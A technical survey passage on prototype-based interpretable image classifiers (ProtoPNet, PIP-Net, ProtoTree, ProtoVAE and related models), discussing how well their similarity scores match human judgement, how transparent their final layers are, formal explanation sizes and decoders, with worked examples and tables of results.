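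Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that people use fine rating scales inconsistently and that the rectangles drawn around matches often include much more than the area that produced the score. In their study, they outlined only the most active area and showed participants two prototype–region pairs at a time. Participants chose the pair whose regions were closer in concept, or answered "both" or "none". The study covered birds, cars and a small set of cats and dogs, and all the classifiers used a ResNet-18.

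| Model | Prototypes that people found acceptable | Matches that people found similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

In this larger study, people rejected more than half of the matches for every model, even though the matches involved the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction. TesNet is the clearest example, since people accepted nearly all of its prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. ProtoPool had the lowest share of accepted matches among the six classifiers tested, so the more salient features that focal similarity produces don't necessarily resemble the prototype.

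Davoodi and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective, which requires a patch to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of other classes, but not close in absolute terms. With a single prototype for each of seven classes of cats and dogs, TesNet still reached about 88% accuracy, although the patches it matched to prototypes looked very little like them. People could still predict ProtoPNet's answer from its explanation in 96% of cases, but they needed only the class numbers and relative scores shown beside the pictures to do so.

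These early results come from convolutional encoders and may not apply to current models. But *Birds look like cars* (2025) still describes agreement with human intuition as an assumption that nobody has tested comprehensively.

### A prototype that looks like a 0 but counts for other digits

A similarity score can agree with human judgement and still mislead, because the last layer determines which class a match supports. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) describes such a case in a model trained to separate handwritten 0s from all other digits. The model had four fixed prototypes, copied from a deeper network, and a decoder that turned them into images. Training adjusted the rest of the model, including the weight of each prototype for each class.

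The model classified 99.83% of test images correctly. One of its prototypes decoded into a clear 0, and the twelve test images closest to it were all well-formed 0s. But when García-Cuesta and colleagues converted the prototype's weights into shares, 66% went to the class "other digits" and only 34% to "0". The model still classified all twelve images as 0s, so the other prototypes must have outweighed this one.

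The images nearest to the prototype did look like it, so the similarity function worked as a user would expect, and the contradiction arose in the weights. This is probably because distances to several fixed points locate an image in the embedding space, much as distances to several satellites locate a phone. The last layer can then use these distances to separate the classes, whatever each prototype looks like. In a related experiment with all ten digits, random vectors that stayed fixed during training worked about as well as learned prototypes, which fits this explanation.

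The study used one simple dataset and did not constrain the weights. ProtoPNet starts with a positive weight between each prototype and its own class, which makes such a reversal less likely. García-Cuesta and colleagues suggest adding training constraints that keep a prototype's effect consistent with its appearance, or checking for contradictory weights after training.

### Later attempts to close the gap

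Elhadri and colleagues still list the difference between human and model similarity as an unresolved problem. Several later designs address part of it. PIP-Net trains on altered copies of images to make its prototypes represent more meaningful content. LucidPPN computes separate scores for colour and for texture in greyscale, so a user can see whether colour caused the match. Other models show several patches for each prototype instead of one, which makes the common pattern easier to spot, but the user still has to name it.

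Elhadri and colleagues describe another method, which learns a reward model from human preferences, then uses it to reweight, reselect and retrain the prototypes. They note that this works poorly when a prototype represents several concepts, because people cannot give it a single clear rating.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits prototypes that match more than one visual pattern. The method collects the patches that strongly match a prototype and links any two whose features are more similar than a chosen threshold. It then finds groups in which every patch is linked to every other and turns them into separate concepts. For example, a prototype that matched both red heads and red wings might be split into two concepts. The method can separate only patterns whose features already differ, so compression artifacts that the encoder confuses with plumage would stay mixed in.

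*DisParQ* (2026) uses a test with an objectively correct answer instead of a similarity rating. Its 120 participants saw a visualisation of a prototype next to a new image with four marked regions, and had to choose the region that the model had matched to the prototype. Random guesses would be right a quarter of the time. Each person answered 21 of these questions and 21 about whether the pictures of one prototype showed a consistent part. Choosing a region is a stricter test than judging whether two patches look alike, because a vague resemblance does not identify the right region if another fits just as well.

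## What makes the final classifier transparent

A final classifier is transparent if a person can trace how each prototype's score changed the score of each class. Because the last layer of their model was simple enough to read, García-Cuesta and colleagues could catch a prototype that looked like a 0 but counted toward other digits. Most designs use a weighted sum of the prototype scores, some take the class of the nearest prototype, and ProtoTree uses a decision tree. A person could work through any of them by hand, but the work ranges from a few comparisons to thousands of multiplications.

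### ProtoPNet's weighted sum

In a weighted sum, each prototype p_j adds its similarity score times its weight w_kj to the total for class k. Chen and colleagues showed the top rows of this calculation for the red-bellied woodpecker and for a competing class, the red-cockaded woodpecker.

| Prototype | Similarity score | Learned weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
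| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third match | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total of all rows** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded, first match | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second match | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third match | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total of all rows** | | | **16.886** |

The head and wing together contribute 12.6 points, and the three printed matches contribute 16.9, about half of the red-bellied total. The printed rows account for 10.0 points of the winning species' 15.9-point lead, so more than a third of the lead comes from prototypes the reader does not see.

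The weights are close to 1 because the first stage of training holds them at 1, with −0.5 for all other classes. Chen and colleagues meant the negative weights, like the separation cost, to keep each prototype specific to one class. But these weights do less than they seem to. Let S_k be the sum of the similarities to class k's own prototypes, and S the sum over all prototypes. The score of class k is then

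S_k − 0.5 · (S − S_k) = 1.5 · S_k − 0.5 · S

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the predicted probabilities, which depend only on differences between class scores. Weights of 1.5 and 0 would produce the same probabilities and train the model the same way. At this stage, the negative weights only make the differences between class scores 1.5 times as large.

The last stage, which changes only the weights, minimises

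classification error + λ · Σ |w_kj|, summed over all prototypes j that do not belong to class k

The penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own towards 0. Chen and colleagues wanted these weights near 0 so that the model would rely less on exclusion, such as "this bird is one species because it does not look like another". With 200 species, exclusion is a weak explanation because ruling out one leaves 199. The optimization problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

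Including other species' prototypes in the score also makes the explanation long, because each species has 10 prototypes of its own and 1,990 that belong to others. If those 1,990 each had a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of −0.01, each would remove only 0.005 points, too little to be worth showing to a user, but together they would remove about 10 points, nearly a third of the woodpecker's total.

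Even a readable weight needs careful interpretation, because other sets of weights may work equally well. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a method that searches among last layers with nearly the same performance, so that a user can require the model to use a chosen prototype. When the method required random prototypes and adjusted the other weights to match, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Raising only the required prototype's weight reduced accuracy sharply. A weight therefore describes how one model uses a prototype in combination with all the others, not how important that feature is for recognising the species.

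### When the inputs are distances

Li and colleagues' digit model also ends in a weighted sum, but its inputs are squared distances, which reverses the meaning of the weights. The prototype that looks like a 7 has a weight of −22.36 for class 7. A squared distance of 0.1 from this prototype lowers an image's score for that class by 2.2 points, while a squared distance of 2 lowers it by 44.7. The correct class tends to score highest because it loses the fewest points. This is reasoning by exclusion, which ProtoPNet was later designed to reduce.

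A strongly negative weight thus marks a prototype's own class. The table gives some of the learned weights for five of the 15 prototypes.

| What the decoded prototype looks like | Weight for 1 | Weight for 2 | Weight for 7 | Weight for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 | 1.64 | 3.64 | −22.36 | 4.04 |
| An 8 | 7.77 | 1.81 | 4.10 | −20.45 |
| A 2 | 1.49 | −13.31 | 1.59 | 3.18 |
| Another 2 | −5.63 | −8.78 | −0.36 | 1.69 |
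| A third 2 | −0.62 | −2.69 | −4.82 | −4.14 |

For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the digit that the prototype's picture resembles. The exception is the third prototype resembling a 2, which counts more for 7 and 8 than for 2. Li and colleagues point out that it would look like a 7 without its tail, and like an 8 if a line joined its upper-left end to its lower-right end. They regard it as shared by all three classes, since an image far from it is unlikely to be a 2, 7 or 8. A user who saw its picture without the weights would probably assign the prototype to the wrong class.

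Squared distances also limit what several prototypes per class can do. If the weights for a class add up to W, and W is not 0, then

w_1 · ‖z − p_1‖² + … + w_m · ‖z − p_m‖² = W · ‖z − p̄‖² + a constant

where p̄ is the weighted average of the prototypes. The score therefore depends only on the distance to a single point. Suppose the two 7 prototypes from the worked example, at (1, 1) and (4, 1), each have weight −1 for the class 7 and no other prototype counts for it. An image exactly at (1, 1) then scores −9, and an image at (2.5, 1), halfway between the two ways of writing a 7, scores −4.5. The model would treat the in-between image as the better 7.

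Anyone can check this arithmetic, but a user who sees two pictures of a 7 will naturally assume that an image only has to resemble one of them to be classified as a 7. ProtoPNet avoids this problem by using a logarithm to convert each distance into a similarity before summing, so the sum no longer reduces to the distance from a single point.

### Scoring sheets that only add points

Banning negative weights would not by itself prevent reasoning by exclusion, because adding the same number to all of a prototype's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, a prototype with weight −0.5 for one species and 0 for the other 199 is equivalent to one with weight 0 for that species and 0.5 for the others. The second version has no negative weights but needs 199 positive ones, so a model that must also keep most of its weights at 0 cannot easily use it.

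*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) combines the two restrictions. Each channel of the encoder's output is a prototype. As in OPAL, a softmax makes the prototypes' values sum to 1 at every position, and a prototype's presence score is its highest value anywhere in the image. The class score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a weight that cannot be negative.

Ordinary training does little to remove useless weights once the right class scores well above the others. For example, class scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1 already give the second class a probability of 98.3%. During training, PIP-Net therefore replaces each class score o with log(o² + 1), which grows slowly for large scores, so lowering the scores of the wrong classes reduces the loss more than raising the score of the right class further.

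After training on bird photographs, 99.3% of the classifier's weights were 0. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder, the model kept 495 prototypes and classified 84.3% of the images correctly. On average, a photograph contained about ten prototypes that counted toward any species, including four that counted toward the predicted one. By comparison, ProtoPNet uses 2,000 prototypes to score every photograph.

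Because a PIP-Net can only add points to class scores, an image without any part it has learned scores near 0 for every class, and the model can return no prediction. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a PIP-Net trained on breeds of cats and dogs. With score thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, it accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. However, the model cannot use the number of times a part appears, because a presence score is the same for one wheel as for four.

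### The nearest prototype, or a path through a tree

KMEx assigns an image the class of its nearest prototype, so the other prototypes matter only because they are farther away. Li and colleagues' weighted sum reduces to this rule if each class has a single prototype with weight −1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The trace is very short, but the rule does not combine evidence from several moderate matches, such as those of the sloppy digit in the worked example.

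*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges part prototypes in a binary decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching node holds one prototype, and an image goes right if the prototype is present and left if it is absent. For example, the tree classified one photograph as a "scarlet tanager" because the bird had a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

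During training every decision is soft. If d is the distance between the prototype and the nearest latent patch, the image goes right with probability exp(−d) and left with probability 1 − exp(−d). Suppose the distances for the chest, the wing and the stripe are 0.1, 0.2 and 2. The image then reaches the scarlet tanager's leaf with probability

0.905 × 0.819 × (1 − 0.135) = 0.64

Each leaf of the tree stores a probability for every class, and the prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each one. With this averaging, every prototype in the tree contributes to every prediction, so tracing a prediction takes no fewer steps than it would with a weighted sum of prototype scores.

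A nine-level tree for classifying birds starts with 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves either predict a single species or give all species nearly equal probability. Removing the second kind leaves about 202 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues then used two methods to make the tree hard, which means that each image follows only one path.

| How the tree decides | Accuracy on birds | Agreement with the soft tree |
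|---|---|---|
| Soft, all leaves contribute | 82.20% | |
| Most probable leaf | 82.19% | 99.9% |
| Right at a node if exp(−d) > 0.5, otherwise left | 82.07% | 98.7% |

A path contains 8.3 prototypes on average and never more than nine. The model still has to compare all the paths to find the most probable leaf, so the chosen path alone does not explain why the others were less probable. The last method in the table does not need this comparison. Any image that gives the same results at the nodes along the path gets the same class, whatever the other prototypes match, so the path is a complete reason for the decision.

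ProtoTree uses the absence of a prototype as evidence, which ProtoPNet's designers wanted to avoid. Nauta and colleagues consider this an advantage because it reduces the number of prototypes and is closer to how people identify things. The two positions can be reconciled, because each absence in a tree is one of at most nine steps, whereas in ProtoPNet's sum the absences would be spread over 1,990 prototypes.

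ProtoTree's reported accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. This difference is weak evidence that the tree structure improves accuracy, because ProtoTree used the larger ResNet50, pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, while ProtoPNet used a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet. An ensemble of five trees reached 87.2%, but a user has to follow up to 45 decisions to understand a prediction.

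### A short trace through unclear prototypes

A short path helps only if its steps mean something to the user. One step in a ProtoTree's path to the white-breasted nuthatch used a patch of sky as its prototype. Another tree used a green leaf to separate the gray catbird from the black tern, because most of the terns in the training photographs had sky or water around them. Such errors are easy to find in the tree, but prototypes near the root, which must divide the remaining species into two large groups, were sometimes hard to interpret.

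The *PIP-Net* paper illustrates the problem using clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A model can solve this task with one prototype that responds to both suns and dogs. Its last layer would be very simple, but a user who thought the prototype represented only dogs would misunderstand how the model classifies every image with a sun.

Nauta and colleagues measured how often prototypes mix different body parts in bird photographs. For each prototype, they took the ten best-matching patches and calculated the share that contained the same labelled body part. On test images, this share averaged 14% for ProtoTree and 46% for ProtoPNet, both with ResNet encoders. ProtoTree, the model with the shortest trace, therefore mixed parts far more often. PIP-Net reached 65% with a ResNet and 93% with a ConvNeXt, which shows that short explanations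 can use consistent prototypes. The difference comes from how the encoder learns, so changing the last layer would not fix it. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that their own model allows a user only to "partially trace the path of classification".

### How many prototypes guarantee a decision

Designers usually show the user a few of the strongest matches, as in the woodpecker example. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked whether these matches are enough to determine the prediction. They define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about the encoded image, such as the scores of certain prototypes, that guarantees the prediction. The model must assign the same class to every image for which these facts hold.

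Their example is a model with five prototypes and two species of penguin.

| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Scores of image A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Scores of image B | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Image A gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model predicts a royal penguin. If the user sees only the strongest match, the explanation is a royal beak with a score of 8. But image B has the same strongest match and score, and it gets 137 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model predicts an emperor penguin.

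A set of matches is sufficient if the predicted class wins whatever values the unlisted scores could take. The explanation lists the k highest scores, so every unlisted score must lie between 0 and the lowest listed one. To test the worst case for each rival class, the procedure gives an unlisted prototype the highest possible score if it favours the rival and 0 if it favours the predicted class. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the listed scores guarantee the prediction. Otherwise the procedure adds the next-highest score and repeats the test.

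For image A, knowing only the royal beak match leaves the other four scores anywhere between 0 and 8. In the worst case, emperor gets 216 points and royal 120, so this match alone does not guarantee the decision. Adding the neck patch, which scores 3, caps the remaining three scores at 3. Emperor can then get at most 81 points while royal gets 95, so the two matches together guarantee the decision. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species and helps only because it limits the remaining scores.

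Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with ten prototypes per class on seven datasets. Guaranteeing a prediction took an average of 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. They conclude that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations, which show about ten matches, are misleading. The averages don't prove this, because a few images with very long explanations could raise them. For cars, the average was 12 for correctly classified images and 141 for misclassified ones.

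The size of these sets depends on the weights and on which prototypes match best. If every prototype had weight 1 for its own class and 0 for all others, and the ten best matches all belonged to the predicted class, none of a rival class's ten prototypes could score higher than the tenth match. No rival could then overtake the predicted class, so ten matches would always be enough. When a decision takes hundreds, either prototypes of other species are among the ten best matches, or the learned weights differ enough from 1 and 0 to affect the result.

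### Does the similarity function change the number?

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that do not use ordinary distance. The table gives the average number of highest-scoring prototypes needed for a guarantee.

| Model | Basis of the similarity score | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Distance | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | Distance, converted by a bell curve | 257 | 63 | 95 |
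| TesNet | Cosine | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | Share of a total of 1 | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| ProtoPool | Distance, maximum minus average | | | 67 |

(The figure for TesNet on pets follows from the reported 4.4%, assuming ten prototypes for each of the 37 breeds.)

No similarity function is best on every dataset. TesNet, which uses cosine similarity, needs the most prototypes on flowers and the fewest on pets. The models also differ in training, number of prototypes and weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the similarity function. The number of prototypes needed also varies widely around the averages. On birds, PIP-Net averages 18 with a standard deviation of 38, and TesNet averages 58 with a standard deviation of 156.

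The last layer probably explains part of PIP-Net's advantage. Most of its weights are 0, so most prototypes cannot add to a given rival class's score, however high their own scores are. Soria and colleagues used this in a second procedure that starts with all the prototypes that contribute to the predicted class, then adds those that could raise the score of its strongest rival. This reduced the average to 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for pets. They recommend sparse, non-negative weights for models that need formal guarantees. They did not prune the prototypes, but note that doing so would shorten every model's explanations.

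Explanations can also include the distances between individual patches and prototypes. By the triangle inequality, a patch's distance to one prototype limits its possible distances to the others. In the worked example, the image at (2, 1) is at distance 1 from the plain 7, which is at distance 3.16 from the prototype of a 1. The image must therefore be at least 2.16 away from the 1, so its distance to the plain 7 is enough to guarantee that the nearest-prototype rule classifies it as a 7.

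ProtoPNet has 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes, so the same approach has to cover 98,000 patch-prototype pairs. In the 2025 experiments, it needed 671 pairs on average for correctly classified bird images and all 98,000 for misclassified ones. Bounds from intersecting spheres are tighter, but in the 2026 experiments they took about 41 minutes to compute per bird photograph, compared with one second for the list of highest scores. For TesNet and the Gaussian model, the calculations on bird photographs exceeded the time limit.

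Soria and colleagues concede that explanations of this size are hardly readable, but regard this as a finding about the networks rather than a fault of their method. The standard is very strict because the worst case lets each unlisted prototype take any score within its limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce, such as a bird that matches every part of a rival species equally well. These sizes are therefore upper limits on what a user would need to see to predict the model's answer for real photographs.

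## Decoders that turn prototypes back into images

A prototype is a vector, and none of the four standard parts can turn it into an image. The encoder only maps pixels to vectors, and it can't simply be run backwards because it discards detail. Many different images may share nearly the same vector, and some vectors may not correspond to any image. ProtoPNet and KMEx avoid the problem by showing the user a training image. A decoder learns the reverse mapping, from the embedding space to pixels, so it can produce an image for any vector.

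The model does not use the decoder to make predictions, so removing it after training would leave every prediction unchanged. High classification accuracy is therefore not evidence that the decoded images show the prototypes accurately, and decoders need separate tests.

### An autoencoder with a four-part loss

Li and colleagues built their digit model as an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image and the decoder learns to restore it. The decoder mirrors the encoder, with four layers that enlarge a code of 2 × 2 × 10 numbers back into an image of 28 × 28 pixels. To show a prototype, the model arranges the prototype's 40 numbers in the same 2 × 2 × 10 shape and passes them through the decoder.

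The whole network minimises one loss with four terms:

E + λ · R + λ1 · R1 + λ2 · R2

E is the classification error. R is the reconstruction error, the average squared distance between the pixel values of a training image and those of its decoded copy. R1 and R2, as before, keep each prototype near a training image and each training image near a prototype. Li and colleagues set all three factors to 0.05.

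R trains the decoder only at places in the embedding space where training images lie, and R1 brings the prototypes to those places. The decoder is a continuous function, so nearby vectors give similar pictures, and a prototype very close to an encoded 7 should decode into something like that 7. R2 spreads the prototypes over the data, so that the model classifies each image with the help of a prototype that resembles it. (In practice, the model looks for the nearest image only within a random batch of 250, because searching all 55,000 at every step would take too long.)

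After training, the reconstruction error averaged 4.22 per digit, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 for each of the 784 pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The 15 decoded prototypes were sharp and mostly looked like real handwriting. Three were 6s that differed in their angle and in where the loop ended, and two were 3s with different curves. A version with the same autoencoder but an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes scored 99.24%, almost the same as the full model.

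### Removing R1 and R2

Li and colleagues tested the two prototype terms on computer-rendered colour images of cars. The task was to recognise which of 11 angles, between −75 and 75 degrees, a car was seen from. They trained a model with 11 prototypes on 1,859 images, then retrained it without one or both terms and compared the decoded prototypes by eye.

| Terms kept in the loss | Decoded prototypes |
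|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | Cars, all in the same average colour |
| R1 only | Some look alike, and together they do not cover all the images |
| R2 only | Do not look like real images |
| Neither | Do not look like real images |

The results match the roles of the two terms. Without R1, a prototype can end up in a part of the latent space that the decoder was not trained on, and several prototypes can end up near the same few images if R2 is removed.

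The complete model classified 93.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.2% for a network without the decoder and prototypes. With only 154 test images, that is a difference of one car (144 correct against 145), so the experiment rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one.

### Why ProtoPNet has no decoder

Digits and rendered cars are much easier to redraw than photographs. Chen and colleagues, three of whom had helped to develop the model, objected that the decoder "fails to produce realistic prototype images" when trained on natural images. For a colour photograph of a bird at 224 by 224 pixels, a decoder has to produce about 150,000 numbers, and most of them describe leaves, sky and lighting that do not help to identify the bird.

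ProtoPNet has no decoder and relies on projection to get images of its prototypes. Chen and colleagues say that removing the decoder made training easier and improved the explanations and the accuracy.

### ProtoVAE's many priors

ProtoVAE, by Gautam and colleagues, brings back the decoder but uses a variational autoencoder instead of an ordinary one. An ordinary autoencoder encodes each image as a single point, and its training does not determine what the decoder produces between those points. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a small Gaussian cloud with a mean μ and a spread σ in every dimension. It then draws a random point z from the cloud, and the decoder has to reconstruct the image from z. Because z changes from one pass to the next, the decoder learns to produce sensible images for a whole neighbourhood of points.

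A second term stops the clouds from shrinking to points or drifting apart. It measures how far each cloud is from a fixed Gaussian, called the prior, with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prior with centre φ and spread 1, this is

KL = ½ · Σ (σ_i² + (μ_i − φ_i)² − 1 − ln σ_i²), summed over all dimensions i

If every σ_i is 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between μ and φ.

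Most variational autoencoders use a single prior at the origin. This draws all classes into one cloud, which a linear classifier can hardly divide. ProtoVAE instead centres a separate prior on each prototype, while all of them share one encoder and one decoder. During training, an image passes through the model as follows:

1. The encoder turns the image x into μ and σ, and the model draws z.
2. The decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂.
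3. The model computes the similarity s_j between z and every prototype φ_j with ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula.
4. A linear classifier turns the similarities into class scores.

The loss adds up the classification error, the orthonormality term that keeps the prototypes of a class apart, and a variational term. For one image whose class has M prototypes, the variational term is

‖x − x̂‖² + Σ_j (s_j / (s_1 + … + s_M)) · KL_j

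where KL_j is the divergence from the prior of prototype j. The fraction is a weight, so an image should be drawn mainly to the prototypes it already resembles. Suppose a class has two prototypes at squared distances 1 and 4 from an image, that every σ_i is 1, and that z happens to equal μ. The similarities are 0.69 and 0.22, which gives weights of 76% and 24%. The divergences are 0.5 and 2, so the nearer prototype adds 0.38 to the loss and the farther one adds 0.49.

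### ProtoVAE's results

Gautam and colleagues compared ProtoVAE with a black-box classifier that had the same small encoder but no prototypes or decoder. They used five datasets, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They also tried a larger encoder, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Black-box counterpart | ProtoVAE | ProtoVAE with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
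| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| QuickDraw | 86.7% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.3% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

ProtoVAE performs about as well as its counterpart or better on all five datasets. The paper describes it as better on every one, but it is 0.1 points behind on the house numbers, a gap well within random variation. Its lead on QuickDraw may be due to longer training, since it trained for ten passes through the data and its counterpart for four.

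When Gautam and colleagues removed the KL part of the loss in an ablation on handwritten digits, accuracy fell to 58.8% and the decoded prototypes were poor. When they removed the orthonormality term as well, accuracy was 98.9%. The classifier can therefore do without the KL part, but accuracy drops if the orthonormality term still spaces the prototypes at a fixed distance while nothing ties the images to them.

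The weights in the variational term may also be more even than the example suggests. The model computes s_j from the random draw z, and the embedding space for digits has 256 dimensions. If the spread stays near 1 in most of them, as the priors encourage, z lies at a squared distance of roughly 256 from every prototype of its class. If an image's μ coincides with one prototype and a second lies √2 away, the spacing that the orthonormality term pushes towards, the squared distances are about 256 and 258, and the weights are 50.2% and 49.8%. With such weights, the KL part draws images towards the middle of their class's prototypes rather than towards any one of them.

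### Prototypes as components of a true mixture

In *ProtoGMVAE*, Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) criticised the weighting for a related reason. When an image resembles a prototype, the similarity is high and the divergence is low, so multiplying them can work against the weighting's purpose. In the example above, the farther prototype contributed more to the loss. The objection has limits, because if an image coincides exactly with a prototype and the random draw stays close to μ, that prototype gets a weight near 100% and a divergence near 0.

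Their model, ProtoGMVAE, uses a single variational autoencoder whose prior is a mixture of K Gaussians. All K components are equally likely in advance, and training determines the centre and spread of each. The centres are the prototypes. For every image, the encoder estimates the probability q_k that the image belongs to component k, and the loss, apart from the classification error, is

Σ_k q_k · (reconstruction error_k + KL_k + ln q_k + ln K)

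where KL_k compares the image's cloud with component k. If all components reconstruct the image equally well, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(−KL_k). In the case with two prototypes √2 apart and all spreads equal to 1, the divergences are 0 and 1, so the best probabilities are 73% and 27%. These weights depend on the difference between the divergences, so a large number of dimensions doesn't level them out.

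A linear layer then computes the class scores from the K probabilities, and its learned weights show which class each prototype supports. Because no prototype belongs to a class in advance, the model can give more prototypes to classes whose images vary more. On Fashion-MNIST, it used only 6 of its 100 prototypes for trousers, which all look very similar.

Blanchard and colleagues measured two properties of the decoded pictures. The first is the mean squared pixel difference between an image and the decoded picture of its best-matching prototype. A low value means the prototypes resemble the data. The second is the pixel variance among decoded prototypes of the same class, where a high value should indicate diversity.

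| | Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ProtoVAE | 99.4% | 91.9% | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy, ProtoGMVAE | 99.1% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Pixel difference, ProtoVAE | 0.0086 | 0.0076 | 0.0031 | 0.0042 |
| Pixel difference, ProtoGMVAE | 0.0041 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 | 0.0031 |
| Variance, ProtoVAE | 0.0525 | 0.0448 | 0.0006 | 0.0069 |
| Variance, ProtoGMVAE | 0.0751 | 0.0791 | 0.0057 | 0.0110 |

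ProtoGMVAE's pictures are closer to the data and more varied on every dataset, but its accuracy is 0.3 to 2.6 points lower. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the mixture prior, which keeps images that look alike close together even when they belong to different classes.

Pixel variance is an unreliable measure of diversity because noise also raises it. PanVAE, a variant of ProtoVAE trained to spread each class's prototypes over a large volume, had a variance of 0.0265 on house numbers, more than four times ProtoGMVAE's. Some of PanVAE's prototypes were pure noise, and removing them lowered its variance to 0.0022. The supplement to *ProtoGMVAE* repeats the comparison after removing PanVAE prototypes that were not the best match for any image during training, and ProtoGMVAE still leads on both measures.

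Blanchard and colleagues also tested ProtoGMVAE and ProtoVAE on classes with known subtypes. They trained each model, with 20 prototypes, to separate odd from even digits, and included some digits far more often than others. A good set of prototypes should show all ten digits. ProtoGMVAE's did, while most of ProtoVAE's decoded into abstract shapes. In ProtoVAE, a few prototypes were the nearest ones for nearly all the test images, so the others lay in regions with hardly any data.

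ProtoGMVAE links pictures to predictions less directly than ProtoVAE, where the similarity function uses the same vector that the decoder turns into a picture. In ProtoGMVAE, a small network computes the probabilities q_k from the encoder's features without measuring the distance to the component centres, and the class scores depend only on these probabilities. Moving a centre after training would therefore change its picture but not any prediction. Only training makes the probability for a given component correspond to that component's picture.

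### Decoding and encoding again

One direct test of a decoder is to encode the image it produces and check whether the result matches the original vector. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024) made this test part of training in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*. GdVAE has one prototype per class, the mean of a Gaussian that describes where the class lies in the embedding space. The model predicts the class whose Gaussian, combined with the class's frequency, best fits the image's embedding z. If the Gaussians all have the same spread, the score difference between two classes is a linear function of z, w · z + b.

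This makes it easy to calculate a counterfactual, an altered image that would get a different prediction. To reach a desired score difference δ by the shortest path, the model moves z to

z + κ · w, with κ = (δ − w · z − b) / (w · w)

For two equally common classes with prototypes at (2, 0) and (0, 0) and spread 1, w is (2, 0) and b is −2. An image at (2, 1) has a score difference of 2, or a probability of 88% for the first class. Setting δ = 0, where both classes are equally probable, gives κ = −0.5 and a new point at (1, 1), which the decoder turns into an image.

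The image is a correct counterfactual only if the encoder maps it back to a point near (1, 1), so GdVAE's loss penalizes any discrepancy. Haselhoff and colleagues tested this by requesting counterfactuals of each image at probabilities from 5% to 95% and comparing these with the probabilities the classifier assigned to the decoded images. With the shortest path, the correlation was 0.95 for handwritten digits and 0.81 for photographs of faces. So even with the penalty, a decoded face does not always have the properties of the vector it came from.

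Using a single prototype per class lowers GdVAE's accuracy only on harder images. On CIFAR-10, GdVAE scored 65.1%, compared with 69.0% for a black-box model with the same encoder. When Haselhoff and colleagues prepared the data as in ProtoVAE, GdVAE scored 76.8% and ProtoVAE scored 76.6%.

A variational autoencoder may also help a model that compares parts, even when training patches still supply the pictures of its prototypes. *ProtoPVAE* (Raut and Huber, 2026) inserts one after ProtoPNet's feature extractor to smooth the embedding space, and otherwise keeps the original formulation. Compared with those in most existing prototype-based models, its prototypes matched the same body part more consistently on bird photographs, and their matches moved less when the image was slightly disturbed. Accuracy remained competitive.

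### What a decoded picture proves

Decoded prototypes are often blurred, partly because of the reconstruction error. If a pixel is white (1) in half of the images that resemble a prototype and black (0) in the other half, the squared error is lowest when the decoder makes it grey (0.5). Details that vary between similar images therefore disappear. Gautam and colleagues regard this blurring as faithful, because a prototype should represent the average of a subset of its class. Their house-number prototypes show a single digit, although many of the training photographs contain neighbouring digits.

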